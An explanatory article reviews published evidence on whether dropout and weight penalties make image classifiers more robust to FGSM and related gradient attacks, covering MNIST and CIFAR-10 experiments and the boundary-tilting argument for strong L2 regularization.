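# Do dropout and weight decay make image classifiers more robust to FGSM adversarial examples?

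## The attack, the two regularizers and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, based on its pixel values. Most classifiers today are neural networks, made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. These networks make few errors on ordinary test pictures, but someone who knows the weights can often make them mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so little that a person would still label it correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named these altered pictures adversarial examples.

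Dropout and penalties on the size of the weights are standard regularizers, used to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns patterns in its training images that do not recur in new ones. Researchers have disagreed since 2013 about whether these regularizers also make a classifier harder to fool. Much of the disagreement concerns the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes little compute.

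### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

Most of the experiments use MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers, usually from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink). It outputs ten scores, called logits, one for each digit. The softmax formula turns these into probabilities that sum to 1.

The loss, written J, measures how wrong the network's answer is. For classifiers it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. The loss on an image is 0.02 if that probability is 98%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. Training by gradient descent computes how J would change with a small change in each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers J. The learning rate controls how far the weights move.

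The same calculation works for the pixels. With the weights fixed, it shows how J would change with a small change in each of the 784 pixel values. This list of numbers is the input gradient, and it takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

### One FGSM attack, step by step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM, which turns the input gradient into an attack with one line of arithmetic:

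x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original image, x' the altered one, ∇ₓJ the input gradient, and ε the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, giving +1 where brightening the pixel would raise the loss and −1 where darkening it would.

Suppose an attacker starts with an image of a 3 and ε = 0.1. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the label "3" with respect to each pixel. If a pixel in a pen stroke has the value 0.60 and a gradient of −0.003, the gradient's sign is −1, so the new value is 0.50. A background pixel with value 0 and a gradient of +0.0002 goes to 0.10, changing by the same amount although its gradient is fifteen times smaller. Another background pixel with a negative gradient would go to −0.10, which is not a valid pixel value, so the attacker normally sets it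 back to 0. The attacker changes all 784 pixels this way and makes only one attempt, without searching for a better change, and the attack succeeds if the network no longer classifies the image as a 3.

FGSM works very well on an undefended network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary convolutional network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, and an FGSM attack at ε = 0.3 reduced that to 6.4%.

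How can such small changes do so much? Consider the simplest possible classifier, a single score that is the sum of each pixel times its weight. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every one of the changes pushes the score the same way. The total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n weights of average size m. With 784 weights of average size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is

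0.1 × 784 × 0.05 = 3.92

For a two-class classifier that turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, a score of 2 means 88% confidence in the right class. If every weight has size 0.05, an FGSM attack that changes each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by 0.1 lowers the score by 3.92, and the confidence falls to 13%. Clipping pixel values at 0 and 1 makes the real shift somewhat smaller, since so much of an MNIST image is empty background. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the effects on the score mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.14, one twenty-eighth of 3.92.

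For a linear score, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. A deep network is not linear, so FGSM relies on the slope at the original image staying roughly accurate across the whole step. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that it often does, because designers choose nearly linear units to make training easier.

### Penalties on the weights

A weight penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the weights. The two common forms are

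L1: J + λ Σ|wᵢ|

L2: J + (λ/2) Σwᵢ²

where the sum runs over the weights and the coefficient λ sets the strength. They differ in how they pull. The L1 term pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size, so weights that contribute little end up at zero and the network relies on fewer connections. The L2 term pulls in proportion to size. Large weights feel it strongly and small ones hardly at all, which leaves many small weights and few zeros.

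Both regularizers were introduced to improve generalization, not to defend against attacks. In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, Krogh and Hertz (1991) proved two benefits of weight decay for a linear network, then extended the argument to networks with hidden layers. Weight decay picks the smallest weight vector that solves the learning problem, removing components the task does not need. At the right strength, it also suppresses some of the effect of errors in the training labels.

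The term "weight decay" comes from what an L2 penalty does under plain gradient descent. With learning rate α, each step becomes

w ← (1 − αλ)w − α∇J

so every weight loses a fixed fraction of itself before the ordinary update. Penalty and decay are then the same procedure under two names. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the identity breaks down under Adam, a popular training algorithm that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. If the penalty sits inside the loss, Adam divides the penalty's pull as well, and weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. Their variant, AdamW, applies the decay separately, so that all weights shrink at the same rate. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) restates the point and extends it to gradient descent with momentum, where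 each step carries over part of the previous one. A paper that reports "weight decay" with Adam may therefore mean either procedure, since popular software libraries long used the name for the L2 penalty.

The coefficients are also hard to compare. Szegedy and colleagues divided their penalty by the number of units in the layer and left out the factor of one half, so in a layer of ten units, their λ = 0.01 is equivalent to λ = 0.002 in the L2 formula above. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, the same decay reported per step would be 0.0002. The same training run could therefore be described by three values, the largest fifty times the smallest. Loshchilov and Hutter also found that the best decay value gets smaller as the number of weight updates grows. So if one author calls λ = 0.001 strong and another calls it weak, they may not disagree.

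### Dropout

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, proposed a remedy that leaves the loss alone and interferes with the units. Each time the network sees a training image, it sets a random selection of units to zero. With dropout rate q, and yⱼ for the output of unit j, the next layer receives

ỹⱼ = rⱼyⱼ, where rⱼ is 0 with probability q and 1 otherwise.

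At test time all units are present, and their outgoing weights are multiplied by 1 − q so that the next layer receives the same input on average as in training. With q = 0.5, this halves the weights. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), a longer account of the method, uses p for the probability of keeping a unit, so its p = 0.8 for input pixels is a dropout rate of 0.2. The two conventions are easy to confuse when comparing experiments.

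Dropout was designed to reduce co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only because particular other units compensate for its errors. Co-adapted units can fit the training set closely but fail on new images. When other units may be missing, each unit has to detect something useful by itself. Dropout also amounts to training a huge number of thinned networks that share their weights, and the full network at test time approximates their average.

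Dropout's benefit on clean images is well documented. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues gave the best published MNIST result for a standard network without special tricks as 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropping half the hidden units cut this to about 130, and dropping a fifth of the pixels as well cut it to about 110. Srivastava and colleagues later trained one architecture with several regularizers and measured 1.62% test error with an L2 penalty alone and 1.25% with the penalty plus dropout. Their lowest error, 1.05%, came from combining dropout with a hard upper limit on the length of each unit's incoming weight vector. The 2012 experiments also used such a limit, so comparing a network trained that way with a plain network would not isolate dropout's effect on robustness.

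Some later work uses test-time dropout, which leaves dropout on while the trained network classifies. This makes the output random, so the same image can receive different scores on two runs. It also means that an attacker computes the gradient on a different thinned network from the one that finally classifies the image.

### Perturbation size, accuracy curves and stronger attacks

FGSM limits the L∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest absolute change to any pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes. On MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels, an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.1 has an L∞ size of 0.1 and, before clipping, an L2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Flipping seven pixels from black to white gives a similar L2 size, about 2.6, but an L∞ size of 1. A network can resist one kind of change and not the other. Some older papers use other measures. Szegedy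 and colleagues, for example, reported the root-mean-square change per pixel, which on MNIST is the L2 size divided by 28.

The usual MNIST budgets of 0.25 and 0.3 are large enough for people to see the changes. Goodfellow and colleagues justified 0.25 on the grounds that MNIST pixels are almost binary, either ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, and people can easily read the altered digits. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 and pointed out that with a budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which makes it impossible for any classifier to tell the digits apart.

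Budgets are far smaller for colour photographs, which carry much of their content in intermediate shades. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, Mądry and colleagues allowed a change of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is 8/255 or about 0.031 of the range. The attack can still be effective because a colour picture of that size has 3,072 input values. The linear score from before, with weights of average size 0.05, would shift by 4.8. Some papers rescale the pixels before training and state ε on the new scale. Goodfellow and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, so their ε = 0.1 does not mean a tenth of the range from black to white.

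The choice of ε is partly a convention, so accuracy at a single ε is not very informative. A better measure is a curve that shows, for each ε, the share of test images the network still classifies correctly when the attacker can perturb them by up to ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy when ε = 0 and falls as ε grows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends plotting the curve to the point where the attack always succeeds and reporting clean accuracy beside it. Researchers can only estimate the curve with the attacks they have. An attack that misses a damaging perturbation makes the network look more robust than it is, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

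Curves for two networks can cross. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), one network outperforms an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05 but does worse at 0.15. RobustBench, the best-known current ranking of robust models, scores each model at one fixed ε with a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) criticizes its reliance on a single ε. When they varied ε under the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, 17 defenses moved by at least five places in the ranking. Dropout or weight decay may therefore help at one value of ε but not at another.

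Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, recomputing the gradient at each new image. After each step, it moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on MNIST from a random starting point, using 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3. PGD is usually a stronger attack than FGSM, and Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone.

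Either attack can also be used to train a network. In adversarial training, the researcher attacks the network in its current state, trains it on the resulting images with their correct labels, and repeats this as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the losses on clean and FGSM images. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images to minimize the worst loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause.

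Measured robustness also depends on which network the attacker uses to compute the gradient. A white-box attack uses the target network itself, while a transfer attack uses a substitute, relying on the tendency of images that fool one network to fool others. Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy with ordinary training. Testing a regularized network on adversarial examples made with a plain one is therefore an easier test, and a good score on it does not establish that the regularized network would withstand an attack on its own gradients.

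Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from the experiments: ordinary regularization, including dropout, gives no significant protection against adversarial examples; strong weight decay does protect a classifier; and dropout helps, whether it is used during training or left on at test time.

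## The case that ordinary regularization gives no real protection

The researchers who first studied adversarial examples came to doubt some early explanations that blamed overfitting and too little regularization. If those explanations were right, dropout and weight penalties ought to prevent adversarial examples. But the researchers could fool classifiers that barely overfit and networks that already had the usual regularizers. Training on the adversarial images themselves helped most in their experiments.

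### Weight decay in the 2013 experiments

Szegedy and colleagues did not use FGSM, which appeared a year later. In their attack, the attacker picks a wrong label l and looks for a perturbation r that makes

c|r| + J(x + r, l)

as small as possible while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second pushes the network towards the wrong label. An optimization algorithm called L-BFGS does the search, and the attacker repeats it with different values of c to find a perturbation that is as small as possible but still changes the label. An FGSM test fixes the size of the change and counts how many images it fools. The L-BFGS test keeps going until it has fooled every image and records how large a change that took, so a larger figure means a more robust network.

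All their MNIST networks had some weight decay. The distortion below is the root-mean-square change per pixel needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero, averaged over those images.

| Network | λ | Training error | Test error | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear softmax classifier | 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
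| Linear softmax classifier | 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.00001 (0.000001 in the last layer) | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.00001 (0.000001 in the last layer) | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Softmax classifier on 400 features learned without labels | 0.000001 | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

A sceptic about weight decay can point to the third row. Szegedy and colleagues chose λ = 1 to see whether adversarial examples would survive an extreme penalty, and they did. The attacker needed a larger distortion, 0.14, but the classifier misread one clean digit in five, an error rate few people would accept for that gain.

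The same three rows also support the opposite view. The distortion rose with each increase in λ and more than doubled overall. Going from 0.0001 to 0.01 raised it by about 60% and lowered test accuracy by only two points, which is not obviously a bad trade-off. The increase also matters for FGSM, because a perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε has a root-mean-square size of at most ε. If an image really needs a distortion of 0.14, FGSM at ε = 0.1 cannot succeed on it, while an image that needs only 0.062 has no such guarantee. The table gives only averages, so it doesn't show how many images would withstand FGSM at a given ε, but the trend favours the stronger penalty.

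Szegedy and colleagues also tested the altered images on classifiers other than the one they had attacked. The λ = 0.0001 classifier misclassified 87.1% of the images made against the λ = 0.01 classifier. The λ = 0.01 classifier misclassified 11.7% of the images made against the λ = 0.0001 classifier, little more than its ordinary training error. Part of this difference comes from the size of the distortions, which averaged 0.1 in the first set of images and 0.062 in the second. But size alone does not explain the 87.1%, because random noise of size 0.1 left the λ = 0.0001 classifier with an error of just 5.0%.

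The table is much less informative about networks with hidden layers. Converted to the L2 formula used earlier, the penalty coefficient was 0.0000002 for every layer of the 100-unit network, a million times smaller than the 0.2 used for the most heavily penalized linear classifier. The low distortion of the hidden-layer networks therefore does not show how a strong penalty would have affected them.

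No network in the table used dropout either. Szegedy and colleagues say that careful use of dropout could cut the clean test error of a network with two hidden layers of 100 units from 1.6% to about 1.3%, but they give no distortion for the dropout version. They did attack AlexNet, a large photograph classifier trained with dropout, and needed an average distortion of only 0.0065 to fool it on 64 images. Dropout therefore did not make AlexNet robust, though it is unknown whether AlexNet would have been even easier to fool without it.

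### Why a classifier that generalizes well may still be fragile

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the sceptical view its theoretical basis. They argued that adversarial examples are caused by the near-linearity of networks rather than overfitting. If they are right, a method that only reduces overfitting would not solve the problem.

Goodfellow and colleagues' simplest evidence is a softmax classifier with no hidden layers. It has 7,850 parameters and was trained on 60,000 images, so it has little room to memorize them. The similar classifier in the first row of the table above had almost the same error on training and test images. FGSM at ε = 0.25 still raised the error of their classifier to 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its wrong answers.

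Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the wrong answers that different networks give to adversarial images. If each network's weak points came from accidents of its own training, two unlike networks should give different wrong answers. The researchers made adversarial images with a deep network and gave them to a softmax classifier. When both made a mistake, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that both had learned roughly the same linear function from the data. They acknowledged that this does not explain every shared mistake, but it is hard to see how overfitting would produce so much agreement.

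Changing the type of network did make a difference. Each unit in a radial basis function (RBF) network responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern. A shallow RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. But RBF units generalize poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not get deeper RBF networks to fit the training data well.

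### The missing comparison with and without dropout

The introduction to the same paper contains the best-known statement of the sceptical view. It says that generic regularization methods, namely dropout, pretraining and model averaging, do not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples. The paper does not directly test this claim for dropout, because it never compares a network trained with dropout to the same network trained without it.

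The closest evidence comes from maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums of its inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained theirs with dropout, but FGSM at ε = 0.25 still produced an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Dropout was therefore not enough to protect the network, though it may have reduced the error, since there is no result for the same network trained without it. The softmax classifier's 99.9% error rate can't serve as that comparison, because the two networks differ in almost every other way too.

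Averaging several networks also gave little protection, which is indirect evidence about dropout because dropout works partly as a form of averaging. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and combined them. The combined classifier had an error of 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve and 87.9% when it targeted just one. Training with random noise, another generic regularizer, did little better. The error under FGSM was 86.2% when training randomly added or subtracted ε at each pixel, and 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε.

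Adversarial training reduced the error from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network also used dropout, so the improvement came on top of whatever dropout contributes. Goodfellow and colleagues had also enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, so the adversarial images may not account for the whole drop. Even so, no generic method in the paper comes close to that error rate.

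Weight penalties aren't on the introduction's list, but Goodfellow and colleagues tested one separately by putting an L1 penalty on the first layer of a maxout network. A coefficient of 0.0025, one hundredth of the ε they used for adversarial training, was already too large, and the network got stuck with more than 5% error on the training set. With smaller coefficients, the network trained normally but got no regularization benefit. They attributed this to the L1 penalty overestimating the damage any single perturbation could do.

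This result is narrower than it may seem. Goodfellow and colleagues were looking for lower error on clean test images, which adversarial training had given them. They do not report how any of the L1-penalized networks performed under FGSM. The network that got stuck classified poorly, but it might have been harder to fool. The paper also does not test an L2 penalty.

### Dropout tested directly in 2015

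Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, did report networks with and without dropout. They used three white-box attacks and gave all of them the same L2 size, 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10:

- The sign attack is FGSM, scaled to the chosen L2 size. An L2 size of 1.5 on MNIST corresponds to ε of about 0.054, and 0.5 on their cropped CIFAR-10 images to about 0.01.
- The gradient attack moves along the gradient itself, so pixels with larger gradients change more.
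- The nearest-class attack estimates which wrong class would take the smallest change to reach, and moves towards it.

The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Dropout | Clean | Sign attack | Gradient attack | Nearest-class attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | No | 97.7 | 28.7 | 20.1 | 7.4 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | Yes | 98.2 | 44.0 | 32.1 | 19.3 |
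| MNIST, LeNet (convolutional) | No | 99.1 | 80.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| MNIST, LeNet (convolutional) | Yes | 99.2 | 76.9 | 53.2 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | No | 85.0 | 51.0 | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Yes | 88.1 | 57.1 | 48.0 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with batch normalization | No | 88.7 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with batch normalization | Yes | 89.5 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 68.7 |

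The largest gain is in the first pair of rows, where dropout raised accuracy under the sign attack by about 15 points. Huang and colleagues concluded that dropout improves robustness but leaves it weak. FGSM adversarial training gave 93.9% accuracy under the same attack. Under the nearest-class attack, it gave 83.6%, compared with 19.3% for dropout.

Even the 15 points may overstate the effect of dropout. The network without dropout had 100 units in each hidden layer, the one with dropout had 200, and the adversarially trained one had 500. In the 2013 experiments, going from 100 to 200 units without dropout raised the minimum distortion from 0.058 to 0.065, so some of the gain could come from the extra units.

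The other rows are worse for dropout. It improved clean accuracy in all four pairs, but under the sign attack it helped in two and hurt in two, lowering accuracy by about four points on LeNet and by a similar amount on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization, which rescales each layer's inputs during training. Batch normalization alone raised accuracy under the sign attack on CIFAR-10 from 51.0% to 76.5%, several times the gain from dropout. Huang and colleagues report only one result for each network, so the smaller differences could be chance variation between training runs. Still, if better generalization led to robustness, dropout should not have lowered accuracy under the sign attack in half of the pairs.

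### Weight decay and dropout against a purpose-built penalty

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, tested both regularizers and compared them with a penalty they had designed for robustness. They began by working out how large a change must be before it can alter a classifier's decision. For a linear classifier that assigns an image x to class c, with weight vector w_c, the smallest L2 change that brings it to the boundary with class j is

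(w_c − w_j)·x / ‖w_c − w_j‖₂

if pixel values may go below 0 or above 1. The numerator is the lead of class c over class j, and the denominator measures how fast that lead can shrink as the pixels change. A nonlinear network has no single slope, so Hein and Andriushchenko replaced the denominator with an upper limit on the slope in the region around the image. The result is a guarantee: no perturbation smaller than the computed size, from any attack, can change the decision.

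They then built a penalty on that slope. For n training images and K classes, with logit f_l for class l, the cross-Lipschitz penalty is

Ω = (1/nK²) Σᵢ Σ_{l,m} ‖∇f_l(xᵢ) − ∇f_m(xᵢ)‖²

where the gradients are taken with respect to the pixels. It pushes the differences between logits to stay nearly constant around each training image. Weight decay and dropout act on the weights and units, and can affect these slopes only indirectly.

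The main experiments used a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Hein and Andriushchenko tried four strengths of each regularizer and two learning rates. On MNIST, the weight-decay coefficients ran from 0.00001 to 0.01 and the dropout probabilities from 0.4 to 0.7. They computed the guaranteed minimum for each image and also ran an attack to search for the smallest L2 change that reaches the decision boundary, keeping pixels between 0 and 1.

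On MNIST, the cross-Lipschitz penalty made networks clearly more robust than weight decay or dropout did, with similar or better clean accuracy. One example compares the methods on a handwritten 1, using the settings that gave each its best clean test performance. The attack needed an L2 change of 1.2 to fool the network with weight decay and 1.1 to fool the one with dropout, and both altered images were still clearly a 1. Fooling the cross-Lipschitz network took a change of 2.6, which made the image look like something between a 1 and an 8. On CIFAR-10, in much deeper residual networks with 32 layers, the attack needed a change 2 to 3 times as large with the cross-Lipschitz penalty as with weight decay or dropout, though clean accuracy was slightly lower.

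Hein and Andriushchenko's results on data augmentation, a standard way of improving generalization, also fit the sceptical argument well. They trained some networks on rotated and cropped copies of the images, with further alterations on CIFAR-10. This lowered the test error on CIFAR-10 but left robustness basically unchanged. To their surprise, it did not make the networks more robust on MNIST either.

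Some results were less unfavorable to the standard methods. They were mixed for the one-hidden-layer network on CIFAR-10. On a dataset of German traffic signs, dropout gave much better clean accuracy than the cross-Lipschitz penalty, and the attack needed changes of about the same size for both. Weight decay did worse than either under the attack, although its guaranteed minimum change was slightly better than dropout's. The factor of 2 to 3 compares weight decay and dropout with a penalty designed for robustness. It means that they fall well short of what a regularizer can do, but they could still be better than no regularization. The experiments also do not give accuracy under FGSM at any ε, because the attack minimized the L2 size of the change.

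### How researchers summed up the evidence

By 2017 the sceptical view was close to a consensus. In a post that February, OpenAI wrote that traditional techniques such as weight decay and dropout generally do not provide a practical defense, and that only two methods had so far provided a significant defense.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a written version of a keynote lecture, Goodfellow (2018) treated dropout separately from weight decay. He wrote that dropout is a good regularizer but does not seem to offer any adversarial robustness, noting that many of the networks in the early attack papers had been trained with it. This is the same indirect evidence as in 2014, and it cannot rule out a modest benefit.

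His objection to weight decay was considerably weaker than his objection to dropout. He wrote that a large enough coefficient does eventually make the weights small enough for the network to become robust, but that accuracy on clean images becomes relatively bad. He added that such claims depend on the problem. Weight decay would therefore still be useful on any task where it made the network robust with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

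The image experiments behind these judgements date from 2013 to 2017, but a more recent test comes from a different field. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) studied neural networks that detect intrusions from records of network traffic. These networks take up to 123 features of each connection as input instead of pixels. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers, with and without dropout at a rate of 0.5, and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and a third method that, like PGD, repeats small gradient steps. Dropout made no significant difference to the share of attacks that succeeded. The five-layer network did slightly better with dropout, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The number of layers, the number of input features and the choice of nonlinear function all had clearer effects.

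This is at least a direct comparison, which the 2014 paper lacked, and it includes attacks stronger than FGSM. But elShehaby and Matrawy averaged their results for the nonlinear functions over different values of ε, numbers of features and numbers of layers. If they pooled the dropout results in a similar way, the confidence intervals mostly reflect differences between those conditions and could hide a small but consistent effect of dropout. Image classifiers also have many more inputs, and neighbouring pixels are related in a way that traffic features are not, so the result gives the sceptical view some support but doesn't settle the question for images.

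### Strong penalties and small networks

The case against dropout is reasonably good. Several teams easily fooled networks trained with dropout, and the one direct comparison on images found that dropout made some networks more robust and others less. But this case covers only dropout during training, since none of these image experiments left dropout on while the network classified the attacked images.

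The case against weight decay has a larger gap. Szegedy and colleagues applied strong penalties only to linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on one layer but did not report its effect under attack, and Huang and colleagues did not vary a weight penalty at all. Hein and Andriushchenko did vary an L2 penalty on a network with a hidden layer, but that layer had 1,024 units, and they chose the range of coefficients for good accuracy on clean images, so they were not looking for penalties strong enough to reduce that accuracy noticeably.

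The choice of ε could also have hidden a benefit. At ε = 0.25, nearly every network without adversarial training fails on most MNIST images, so a regularizer that helped at 0.05 or 0.1 might show almost no effect. Szegedy and colleagues' linear classifiers suggest that weight decay could help at those smaller values. Testing this would require training small networks with much stronger L2 penalties and measuring their accuracy under FGSM over a range of ε, preferably on a task easy enough that the networks could still classify clean images well.

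## The case that strong weight decay does help

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, tried a much stronger penalty than earlier network experiments used. They explained why a strong L2 penalty should move a linear classifier's decision boundary away from the images, then tested this on pairs of MNIST digits and on a small convolutional network. The same year, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor tested strong penalties against FGSM itself, on a digit task where Goodfellow and colleagues had reported an almost total failure.

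### The size of the weights scales the loss

Take a linear classifier that separates two classes of images, I and J. It gives an image x the score

s(x) = w·x + b

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The classifier answers J when the score is positive and I when it is negative, and the images with a score of exactly 0 form the decision boundary. The score is also a rescaled distance to that boundary:

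s(x) = ‖w‖ d(x)

Here ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights, and d(x) is the signed L2 distance from x to the boundary, positive on J's side and negative on I's.

Doubling w and b doubles every score but does not move the boundary, so an attacker needs the same perturbations as before to change the classifier's decisions. Small weights therefore do not protect a classifier in themselves, but the norm matters because of its effect during training.

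Let y be +1 for an image of class J and −1 for an image of class I, so that y·d(x) is positive whenever the classifier is right. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier that outputs a probability, minimizes the average over the training images of

ln(1 + e^(−‖w‖ · y·d(x)))

so the norm multiplies each distance before the loss formula turns it into a cost.

Suppose image A lies 2 units from the boundary on the correct side, and image B lies half a unit away on the wrong side. With ‖w‖ = 10, the loss is about 0.000000002 on A and 5.0 on B. Shifting the boundary by 0.1 in B's favour lowers B's loss by 0.99, while the same shift in A's favour barely changes A's loss. With ‖w‖ = 0.1, the losses are 0.60 on A and 0.72 on B, and the same shifts lower them by 0.0045 and 0.0051. So training mostly corrects mistakes when the norm is large, but when it is small, a correctly classified image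 influences the boundary almost as much as a misclassified one.

In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, Tanay and Griffin derive how the size of ‖w‖ changes what training optimizes. When ‖w‖ is very large, the loss on a misclassified image grows in proportion to its distance from the boundary and the loss on every other image vanishes, so training minimizes the average distance by which images fall on the wrong side. When ‖w‖ is very small, the logistic loss is close to the straight line ln 2 − ½‖w‖·y·d(x), so training raises the average of y·d(x) over all the images, which they call the adversarial distance, d_adv. The training loss includes a penalty λ‖w‖². The norm can grow freely when λ is small, but a larger λ shrinks it and moves training toward the second goal.

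### Tilted boundaries

Why should repairing mistakes bring the boundary closer to images that were on the right side all along? Many different boundaries can separate the training images about equally well, and some of them run very close to the images. If the two classes have the same number of training images, then

d_adv = ½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ

where i and j are the average images of classes I and J, ‖j − i‖ is the L2 distance between them, and θ is the angle between the weight vector w and the straight line from i to j. Tanay and Griffin call θ the tilting angle. At θ = 0 the adversarial distance is half the distance between the two averages, the most it can be. The nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average, has this angle. As θ approaches 90°, the adversarial distance falls to zero.

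Two pixels are enough for an example. Say that pixel A averages 0.2 in class I and 0.8 in class J, and that pixel B is 0.5 in every ordinary image, so ‖j − i‖ = 0.6. A classifier with a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B has θ = 0 and

d_adv = ½ × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3

A second classifier has a weight of 1 on A and 10 on B, with b chosen so that its boundary still passes midway between the averages. Its cos θ is 1/√101, or 0.0995, which makes the angle about 84° and

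d_adv = ½ × 0.6 × 0.0995 = 0.03

The two classifiers agree on every ordinary image, because B never varies in those images. But changing B by 0.03 moves the average image of either class across the tilted boundary. FGSM, which changes both pixels, needs an ε of only 0.027, compared with 0.3 for the untilted classifier.

One odd training image is enough to cause the tilt. Suppose an image from class J has A = 0.4 and B = 0.52. The tilted classifier labels it correctly, but the untilted one puts it in class I. If the training loss counts only mistakes, the tilted boundary is better. But an L2 penalty is 101 times as large for the tilted boundary, because its squared weights sum to 101 instead of 1. With a large enough λ, the untilted boundary has the lower total loss, even though it misclassifies one image.

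The tilt can have almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. Tanay and Griffin had already made this argument in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), with a calculation for normally distributed data. When the variance along one direction is a millionth of that along the other, rotating the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classifier's answer on only 0.2% of images.

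This account contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that many tiny pixel changes add up, since the two-pixel classifier is fragile with too few pixels for that to happen. Tanay's short article *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018) went further and attributed adversarial examples in two-class linear classification mainly to overfitting. The sceptics had rejected overfitting as a cause partly because fragile linear classifiers make almost as many errors on training images as on test images. But a boundary can tilt along directions in which ordinary images hardly vary without changing either error rate much. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as overfitting. Proponents of the tilting argument still have to show that real classifiers tilt this way, and that a weight penalty can correct the tilt without an unacceptable loss of accuracy.

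### Support vector machines on pairs of digits

Tanay and Griffin tested this with support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that use the hinge loss, max(1 − y·s(x), 0), instead of the logistic loss. The same two limits apply to the hinge loss. For each of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits, they trained 81 SVMs on 3,000 images per digit, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 10 million.

With the strongest penalties, the boundary was parallel to that of the nearest-centroid classifier, and the adversarial distance was largest. As the penalty λ decreased, the boundary tilted towards directions in which the images vary little, and it fitted the training images better. At the weakest penalties, it shifted to correct a few remaining errors, the adversarial distance became very small, and the weights no longer formed an interpretable pattern. The boundary tended to tilt more for pairs of digits that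 are hard to separate, such as 7 and 9, than for an easy pair such as 0 and 1.

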